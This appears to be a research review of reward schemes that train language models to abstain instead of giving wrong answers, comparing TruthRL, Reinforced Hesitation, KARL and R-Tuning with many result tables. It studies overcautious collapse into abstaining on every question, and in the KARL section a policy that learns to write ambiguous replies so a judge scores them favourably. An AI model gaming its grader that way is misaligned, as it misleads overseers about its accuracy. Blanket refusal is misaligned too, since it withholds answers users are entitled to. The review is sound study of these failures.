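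Zhang and colleagues then trained models with the binary reward and added a filter afterwards. The best filter was a small classifier that used the model's internal state to estimate whether an answer was correct. At TruthRL's coverage, this combination had an error rate of 26.0%. Its lead over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on average on the other two models. Similar results are therefore possible without a ternary reward, and a filter lets the developer change the coverage after training. However, the classifier needs a set of answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and it is a second component to maintain.

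TruthRL's advantage over R-Tuning also shrinks on AbstentionBench, a different kind of test that includes questions with false premises or missing information. Pan and colleagues retrained both methods and measured F1, which here combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. They averaged the scores over six datasets, each representing one category. With Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL averaged 77.8 and R-Tuning 75.1. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 86.0 and 85.6. Each figure comes from a single run, and TruthRL was trained for only 20 steps.

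Changing the abstention reward may give little control over how often the policy abstains. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with an abstention reward of −1, the same as for an error, it answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward to 0 made little further difference. Chow's rule predicts a gradual change, since the confidence threshold for answering rises from 5% to 50% as the reward goes from −0.9 to 0.

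GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain the jump. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, an abstention reward of −0.9 gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, exactly as a reward of 0 does. Wei and colleagues saw a steadier response in their comparison, from 15.4% to 33.7% abstentions, so how well the reward controls abstention probably depends on the questions and on whether the model has documents to consult.

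The same fixed reward can also make a policy abstain almost always, according to *KARL* (2026). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that this collapse can happen only when answering every training question would lose points on average, a condition that TruthRL's training data may not have met.

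## Reinforced Hesitation: changing the price of a wrong answer

TruthRL sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That penalty is probably too lenient for medical questions. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation to train separate models with penalties from 0 to 20. Before training, they checked whether a warning in the prompt would be enough.

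### Warning a model about the penalty

The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,319 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), 1,273 medical exam questions (MedQA) and 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Every prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer. Four of the five prompt versions also stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and told the model to maximize its expected score.

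With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. A model that answers everything and gets 95% right would average 0.95 − 100 × 0.05 = −4.05 points per problem, while one that always abstains would earn 0. Yet on GSM8K, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of problems whatever the penalty. On MedQA, no model ever abstained, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%.

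The exceptions were on GPQA, where the models were right only 24% to 74% of the time. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100 points per error, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Even at that penalty, GPT-4o answered 79% of the questions.

In one GSM8K transcript, DeepSeek-V3 notes an ambiguity, drafts "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then answers $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues present this as an error. The problem asks for the later combined salary of two people. One earned $40,000, which was 30% more than the other, and then got a 40% rise. If both got the same rise, the total is 1.4 × (40,000 + 40,000/1.3) = $99,076.92, so the answer key may be wrong. Large penalties magnify the effect of such flaws. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, even a perfect solver averages 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01 points at a penalty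 of 100.

### Abstention in newer models

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. More recent tests by Kalai and colleagues support a narrower conclusion, because the four frontier models they tested did abstain more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, though far too rarely.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested open models on short factual questions in November 2026. The main group was 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. Some prompts stated a confidence threshold for answering. Others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

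| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

One line of text raised abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect or slightly reduced it. So the prompt greatly changed how often these models abstained, but they did not adjust to the threshold it stated. Mohamadi and colleagues also specified the abstention reply, yet their models almost never abstained, perhaps because the models were stronger and most of the questions were easier. Moon's 12 models answered only 35% to 61% of questions correctly when told to answer everything.

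Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain the weak response. Moon also gave the models a threshold and the probability that their own answer was correct, then asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

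*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar pattern in GPT-4o. GPT-4o's abstentions depended almost entirely on its own confidence, and the stated threshold had little separate effect. A model fitted to its choices predicts that, with a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o would abstain half the time even at 80% confidence. It abstained too often in that test, but too rarely on GPQA.

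The best available measure for the newest commercial models is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. The penalty is 1, meaning a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so a model with equal numbers of each scores zero. The best score was 4.8 when the benchmark launched in November 2025. On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 43.

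Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of the questions correctly, so its index implies that it gets about 24% wrong and declines, or only partly answers, the other 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer nearly three times out of four. Most of the progress since 2025 may come from greater knowledge rather than better judgement about when to abstain. A model with one billion parameters has the lowest rate of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, at 1%, so it must decline nearly everything it doesn't get right.

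### Training a separate model for each penalty

Reinforced Hesitation uses the same ternary reward as TruthRL but varies the penalty λ for a wrong answer, so the ideal policy answers only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

Mohamadi and colleagues first tested Reinforced Hesitation on Knights and Knaves, the puzzles about truth-tellers and liars that Xie and colleagues also used. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven characters, two thirds of them easy and one third hard. They prompted the model to reply "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, which made abstentions likely to appear in the rollouts from the start. They sampled eight rollouts per puzzle at a temperature of 1, without top-p sampling, and trained without a KL penalty.

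At λ = 0, the trained model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. These models abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and on 60% to 95% of hard ones.

The run at λ = 10 was less smooth. The model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300, while its abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. It could recover because it still occasionally attempted easy puzzles. At 97% abstention, a group of eight responses has a 22% chance of containing at least one attempt, and a correct attempt among abstentions gets a positive advantage.

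At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues describe this as the conservative end of the range, but it was a poor result even at that penalty. When they scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it earned 0.559 points per puzzle, whereas constant abstention earns 0. The model was therefore capable of a policy that answered the easy puzzles, but training at λ = 20 did not produce one.

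Some of the published error rates are inconsistent. At λ = 1, the model solved 77.5% of puzzles and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves 3% for errors and malformed answers, but the published figure is less than 2%. One figure caption gives an error rate of 10% to 15% for penalties of 10 and above. That can't be right for λ = 10, because a model with 10% errors would score below zero at a penalty of 20.

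### Mathematics and medicine

The second experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. All the models started from a short warm-up that taught them to put answers in boxes. The results below come from 2,538 problems with 16 attempts each, and malformed answers count as wrong.

| λ | Confidence needed | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Conditional accuracy |
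|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

The first increase in λ, from 0 to 1, loses by far the fewest correct answers for each error avoided. It removes 5.2 wrong answers per hundred and loses only 0.9 correct ones. Raising λ from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 wrong answers but loses 19 correct ones, or nearly eight for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if it does only five times as much.

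Mohamadi and colleagues also scored every model at every penalty. At penalties of 0, 1 and 10, the model trained with that penalty scored highest. At 2, the λ = 1 model was slightly ahead, and at 5, the λ = 2 model was. Both leads were at most 0.01 points per problem, so models trained with neighbouring penalties were nearly interchangeable. The researchers chose each model's checkpoint using the same problems they report results on, which slightly inflates the scores.

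The λ = 0 model's accuracy on the problems that other models declined helps show whether those abstentions were well placed. It solved only 33.6% of the 154 problems on which the λ = 1 model usually abstained, compared with 88.5% overall. It solved 75.2% of the 878 problems on which the λ = 10 model usually abstained. Many of the λ = 10 model's abstentions therefore gave up a correct answer, but 75% is still below the 91% accuracy needed for answering to be worthwhile at that penalty.

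Medical questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and coverage fell much more on them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. At λ = 0, it answered every question, with 50.1% accuracy. At λ = 2, it answered 21% of questions with 75.5% accuracy, and at λ = 5, it answered only 7% with 87.0% accuracy. Results were similar on MedQA, whose questions are much longer and were not used in training.

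At λ = 10, the medical model abstained on 99.6% of questions. Unlike the total abstention on puzzles, this may be close to the best it could do. With a penalty of 10, the λ = 5 model's answers would have lost about 3 points per hundred questions.

### Why a malformed answer costs more than an error

When a program scores responses, one without the right tags can't earn credit, but a designer still has to decide how much to penalize it. Reinforced Hesitation subtracts the usual λ for failing to give the correct answer and another 0.5λ for the bad format. The total reward of −1.5λ is lower than that of any correctly formatted response.

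If a malformed answer were penalized less than a wrong one, a policy could reduce its penalty by leaving out a tag. With a reward of −0.5λ, for example, a malformed answer would score better on average than a well-formed one whenever the chance of being right was below 0.5λ/(1 + λ), which is 45% at λ = 10. Saying "I don't know" would score better still, but training can favor it only if it appears among the sampled rollouts. If malformed answers carried no penalty at all, the policy would have a second way to abstain that is useless to the reader.

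The next table shows the Dr. GRPO advantages at λ = 10 for a group with four wrong answers, three malformed ones and one abstention.

| Reward for a malformed answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Malformed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (half the cost of an error) | +6.88 | −3.13 | +1.88 |
| −10 (same cost) | +8.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| −15 (Reinforced Hesitation) | +10.63 | +0.63 | −4.38 |

With the lighter penalty for malformed answers, the update reinforces them. Mohamadi and colleagues used a heavier penalty, which prevents this but, like format rewards, slightly reinforces readable wrong answers as long as malformed ones lower the group's average reward. The update reinforces abstention much more strongly, and the side effect disappears once the policy has learned the format.

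Scaling the extra penalty for malformed answers with λ keeps them distinct from wrong answers whenever λ is above zero. With a fixed extra penalty of 0.5 points, a malformed answer would lose 20.5 points at λ = 20 and a readable wrong answer would lose 20, so training would only weakly favor the readable one. At λ = 0 the extra penalty vanishes, and Mohamadi and colleagues had to change some training settings for the puzzle run at that value to control the format. On MATH, 1.6% of answers were malformed at λ = 0, compared with 0.2% at λ = 1 and none at λ = 5.

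On the puzzles, however, most of the early format failures occurred because responses were too long. A response that reached 4,096 tokens without finishing counted as malformed, which initially happened on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. A long attempt therefore risked a penalty of 1.5λ, while giving up early carried no penalty.

This probably influenced what the model learned to treat as a reason for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions. The model cited effort or time in 59% of them, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and the difficulty of the puzzle in only 23%. In one example at λ = 10, the model followed a line of reasoning that had led to the solution at λ = 0, but stopped just before reaching the solution. With a higher token limit, the same penalties might have produced fewer abstentions.

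### Raising the reward for abstaining instead

A designer can keep the penalty for errors fixed and vary the reward for "I don't know". Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention. Answering pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Setting this equal to λ/(1 + λ) gives

λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

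They trained two small models on MedMCQA with GRPO. The table shows their rewards, converted into λ, and the percentages of correct, wrong and abstained answers.

| r | Equivalent λ | Confidence needed | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
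| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors without severely harming accuracy. This holds for Qwen3-4B, but Granite lost two thirds of its correct answers at r = 0 and all of them at 0.3. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of questions and Qwen3-4B on 67.5%. The same reward is therefore much riskier for a model whose average accuracy is below the confidence needed to justify answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's losses are far too large to be due to chance.

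On MATH, Granite had the opposite problem. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of problems, so about one in 400 groups of eight would contain an abstention. Reinforcement learning with r = −0.25 raised its accuracy to 66% but left abstention at zero, because there were almost no abstentions to reinforce.

To make abstentions more common, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to imitate examples. In one version, they randomly replaced 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". In the other, they used R-Tuning, which put "I don't know" where the original model had been wrong. R-Tuning produced about 60% abstentions before reinforcement learning began.

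| Training on MATH | r | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Random abstentions first | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 57% |
| R-Tuning first | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |

Both versions solved the exploration problem because the models now abstained often. Jha and colleagues point out that random abstentions halved the untrained model's errors and lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, however, the model with random abstentions had 31 points lower accuracy and only an 8-point lower error rate. It was also less accurate when it answered. The supervised step had apparently damaged its mathematical ability or stopped it from improving.

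Surprisingly, random labels did better than labels based on what the model knew. Jha and colleagues suggest that R-Tuning used too many abstentions for the model to recover, and propose limiting them to 20% or 30%. This explanation fits MATH but not MedMCQA. On MedMCQA, the R-Tuning model abstained on only 4% to 8% of questions at every reward they tried, and it gave more correct answers than the model trained on random abstentions. A prompt that makes abstention a normal reply, as in the puzzle experiment, is an easier way to get abstentions into the rollouts.

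### Training a model to state its confidence

All these methods fix the price of an error before training. An alternative is to have the model give an answer with a stated confidence q and let the user decide how much confidence is enough. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues, does this with a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

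reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer thus earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p. For p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20. At the best q, the reward is p², so the model also gains from becoming more accurate.

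For an application with penalty λ, the user withholds every answer with a stated confidence below λ/(1 + λ). If the confidence is accurate and both methods produce the same candidate answers, this rule gives the same decisions as the ideal policy under Reinforced Hesitation, and one model serves every penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on MATH and compared it with their five specialists. The lead is the difference in points per hundred questions when each wrong answer loses λ points.

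| λ | Stated confidence: correct / wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: correct / wrong | Lead of Reinforced Hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% / 11.3% | 88.5% / 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | +18.6 |

They attribute the lead to training directly for the final decision, which avoids the harder intermediate task of estimating a probability. The table also suggests a simpler cause. The results for λ = 2 and λ = 5 are almost identical, so the model hardly ever stated a confidence between 67% and 83%. The strictest cutoff removed many correct answers with a stated confidence between 83% and 91%.

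Better cutoffs would narrow the confidence model's gap with Reinforced Hesitation. At λ = 10, the model would score 80.9 − 10 × 5.8 = 22.9 points with the 83% cutoff, instead of 16.7 with the theoretically correct one, which reduces the gap from 18.6 to about 12 points. At λ = 2, the 50% cutoff would reduce the gap from 4.4 to 1.2. Choosing these cutoffs requires labelled problems, but the researchers also used labelled problems to choose the specialists' checkpoints. Reinforced Hesitation would still be ahead, most clearly when errors are penalized heavily.

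Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same confidence reward from the opposite direction. They began with a threshold t and gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which is the scheme of Jha and colleagues with r = 2t − 1. A model that states confidence q answers at every threshold below q and abstains at the rest. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

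q + ∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = 2q − q²,

and a wrong one earns −q². Training on the Brier-style reward is therefore the same as training for every possible penalty at once.

They used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, then tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. It scored 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. Given one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one higher confidence 90% of the time, compared with 79% after ordinary training and 71% for GPT-5, which answered far more problems correctly. Its confidence percentages were slightly less accurate than GPT-5's, with an average calibration error of 0.177 compared with 0.160.

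The skill transferred only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, where the small model answered only 5.8% of questions correctly, its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues compare this with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45, but errors this large mean that both models' confidence percentages were far from their actual accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also found that PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, could supply the confidence estimate without changing the model's output. Its calibration error was only 0.061 on BeyondAIME but 0.67 on SimpleQA, where the model's stated confidence was much better calibrated.

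Confidence training can also fail. When Moon used imitation to train OLMo 3 7B to state its confidence more accurately, two of three runs produced a model that stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. Giving nearly every answer the same confidence reduces the average error, but it can't separate good answers from bad ones. The same training worked much better on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Telling a single model the penalty

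Training five specialists takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one MATH model with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in each prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 across the specialists.

A policy that ignores the stated penalty has the same expected reward as it would under a fixed penalty equal to the average, (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5 = 3.6. Another model, trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 to test whether this was happening, did slightly better than the model trained with varying penalties. This suggests that the changing penalty acted largely as noise during training.

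This may be partly because all eight rollouts in a group have the same penalty, so an update never directly compares behaviour at two penalties. The outcomes also rank the same way at every penalty above zero, with a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. The best decision depends on the penalty only for questions of intermediate difficulty. A model that is right 70% of the time should answer at λ = 2 and abstain at λ = 5, but for every penalty from 1 to 10, a model that is right 20% of the time should abstain and one that is right 95% of the time should answer.

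Wu and colleagues had less success. They drew the threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and penalized each error by t/(1 − t). The model's abstentions barely changed with t, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Their choice of thresholds may have made this worse, because the average penalty is infinite. A policy that did not depend on t would then do best by abstaining whenever it might be wrong.

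Moon trained OLMo 3 7B by imitation to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training and that should have led it to answer more. Training on four thresholds corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from 5% to 93%.

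A program outside the model can apply the threshold reliably. Moon asked each of the 12 models in a new chat whether its answer was correct, converted the probability of "yes" into an estimated accuracy using labelled questions, and withheld answers below the threshold. Coverage then fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. But the conversion has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another set about more obscure subjects, the result at the 75% threshold was worse than abstaining on every question.

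### Passing on a declined question

Mohamadi and colleagues combine models trained for different penalties into what they call a cascade. The λ = 10 model gets each question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the λ = 5 model, then to those for 2, 1 and 0, until one answers. The table shows the results on MATH when the cascade stops at different points. The last two columns score these results with penalties of 1 and 10, in points per hundred questions.

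| Models used | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average queries | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 1.00 | 60.1 | 35.4 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 1.34 | 77.3 | 28.9 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 1.46 | 80.5 | 24.4 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 | 81.7 | 19.9 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 | 80.0 | −9.6 |

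The full cascade was slightly more accurate than the λ = 0 model alone, which answered 88.5% of questions correctly. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model raised accuracy to 91.1%, but required about ten times as many queries as the cascade. The last model in the cascade is the least useful if errors matter, because it adds 1.4 percentage points of correct answers and 3.1 points of wrong ones. With a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer, every model after the first lowers the score.

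A simpler version asks the same model again after it abstains, because another random sample may solve the problem. With up to 16 attempts, the λ = 1 model solved 90.3% of the MATH problems using 1.43 queries on average. It solved slightly more problems than the full cascade with slightly fewer queries, and this version requires only one trained model.

On the puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 model's accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Of the 19 additional answers per hundred puzzles, 15 (79%) were correct, compared with about 95% of the answers it gave on a single attempt. At a penalty of 1, 79% is well above the 50% needed for answering to score better than abstaining, but a penalty of 5 requires 83%, so it would be better to accept the original "I don't know".

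## KARL: why training can end in constant abstention, and a reward that adapts

A heavy penalty for errors can produce a model that declines every question, as happened in the puzzle experiment of Mohamadi and colleagues at λ = 20. This can also happen with TruthRL's fixed ternary reward, whose penalty is only 1. In April 2026, Cheng Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University named this failure the "abstention trap". To avoid it, they proposed *KARL*, a method in which the reward for abstaining depends on whether the policy currently seems able to answer the question.

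### How the trap closes

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google searches. With a binary reward, abstentions soon disappeared and accuracy rose, whereas with the fixed ternary reward, abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell. This early drop in accuracy occurred at batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, and at 64 the model soon abstained on every question.

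To find out why training can end in constant abstention, KARL sampled eight responses to each question and sorted the groups by content. A group directly affects abstention only if it contains both abstentions and other responses. Most commonly, these mixed groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, so abstaining had the highest reward.

In a group of four responses with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, where the 0 is for abstaining, the abstention gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73. If the designer changes the 0 to −0.9, the advantage is still 0.075/0.0433 = +1.73, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the change, as it did in TruthRL.

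The table adds a second group, which contains a correct answer, and shows the abstention's advantage with and without the division.

| Group of four | Reward for abstaining | With division (GRPO) | Without division (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | 0 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| Same group | −0.9 | +1.73 | +0.075 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | 0 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Same group | −0.9 | −0.50 | −0.425 |

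The last column is derived from the formulas rather than reported in *KARL*, whose experiments all used the division. With a reward of −0.9, GRPO reinforces abstaining in the first group about 3.5 times as strongly as it discourages it in the second. Without the division, the second group has nearly six times as much influence as the first. Dropping the division would therefore give the designer more control, but the first group would still favour abstaining.

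Each of these updates makes abstentions more common. If a policy abstains 99% of the time on some question, 92% of its groups of eight contain only abstentions and provide no learning signal. It can then start answering more often only through rare attempts that turn out to be correct, as the λ = 10 puzzle model did.

Che and colleagues' condition for this collapse is that answering every question loses points on average. The test results for Natural Questions suggest that this can change during training. Before training, Llama gave 38.7 correct and 55.3 wrong answers per hundred questions, a net loss of 16.6 points. After training with the binary reward, it gave 56.3 correct and 43.7 wrong, a net gain of 12.6. A policy that first learns to answer better may therefore get past the period when collapse is most likely. Qwen2.5-7B did not, since it still got 63% of the questions wrong after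 binary training.

### KARL's reward and its two stages

KARL treats a question as solvable if at least one rollout in the group is correct. The reward is then:

| Group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct rollout | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct rollout | none | +1 | −1 |

Unlike TruthRL's fixed knowledge labels, KARL's estimate is new at every update and comes from rollouts that GRPO needs anyway.

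By itself, this reward does not weaken the trap in a group without correct answers. Three errors at −1 and one abstention at +1 still give the abstention an advantage of +1.73. The reward differs from the fixed ternary one only when the group contains a correct rollout, in which case an abstention scores as low as an error.

Most of the protection against constant abstention has to come from the training schedule. In the first half of training, 50% of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, a group containing only errors and abstentions gets equal rewards, so it produces no update. The other 50% use KARL's reward, which keeps some abstentions in the rollouts. In the second half, every question uses KARL's reward, so that the remaining errors can turn into abstentions.

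The training set had 19,200 questions, and the model answered in at most 64 tokens without writing out any reasoning. A text search first picked out the abstentions, and then a larger Llama model judged whether answers were correct. When the judge also had to identify abstentions, the policy learned to write ambiguous responses, which could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't.

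### R-Tuning as the supervised alternative

One baseline was R-Tuning, which teaches abstention by imitation. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because the model has to reproduce answers it doesn't know. They asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. Then they trained it on the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

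The original R-Tuning model therefore still gives an answer, which a user can ignore if the model is unsure. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. The R-Tuning baselines in *KARL* and *TruthRL* replace the answer.

The 2023 experiments measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are its correct ones. On exam questions from subjects seen in training, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score to 68.9, from 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. R-Tuning was less reliable in new domains. On one set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 without it.

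### What KARL gains and gives up

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Points per hundred questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41.2% | −16.6 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 57.4% | 6.4 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 56.3% | 12.6 |
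| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75.2% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 71.9% | 26.0 |

Training with the fixed ternary reward did not end in constant abstention here. The researchers searched over batch sizes, so this figure probably comes from a run that was less affected by this problem.

Binary training still gives the most correct answers, 13.6 more per hundred questions than KARL, so the paper's claim that KARL preserves accuracy holds only in comparison with the untrained model. But KARL makes 27 fewer errors per hundred than binary training. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, KARL scores higher than binary training when the penalty for an error is more than about half a point. Compared with the fixed ternary reward, KARL gives 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones, so the fixed reward scores higher when the penalty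 is more than 1.5 points.

Gao and colleagues then tested the models on easier trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge), none of which they used in training. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Its last row shows the Natural Questions test repeated with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test and model | Prompt only | R-Tuning | Binary | Fixed ternary | KARL |
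|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ, Llama | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 66.0 / 0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 | 82.4 / 0 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 9.3 / 87.4 / 3.3 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

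R-Tuning transferred worst. On ARC-Challenge, it made Llama decline 88% of the questions, although the untrained model answered 82% correctly. With either model, KARL's accuracy was never more than 3.7 points below that of prompting.

In the last row, if each error subtracts one point, Qwen scores 6.8 points per hundred questions with the fixed ternary reward and 2.1 with KARL. The fixed reward left Qwen abstaining on 83% of questions, which resembles the trap, but Qwen can answer so few questions correctly that declining most of them is sensible. At the same penalty, KARL scores higher than the fixed reward in the other seven combinations of model and test set.

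On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the fixed reward cut Llama's correct answers from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL cut them only to 62.5%.

### How much the adaptive reward contributes

Gao and colleagues varied the share of first-stage questions that used the binary reward, again with Llama on Natural Questions.

| Binary share in the first stage | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
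| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |
| 50%, with no second stage | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |

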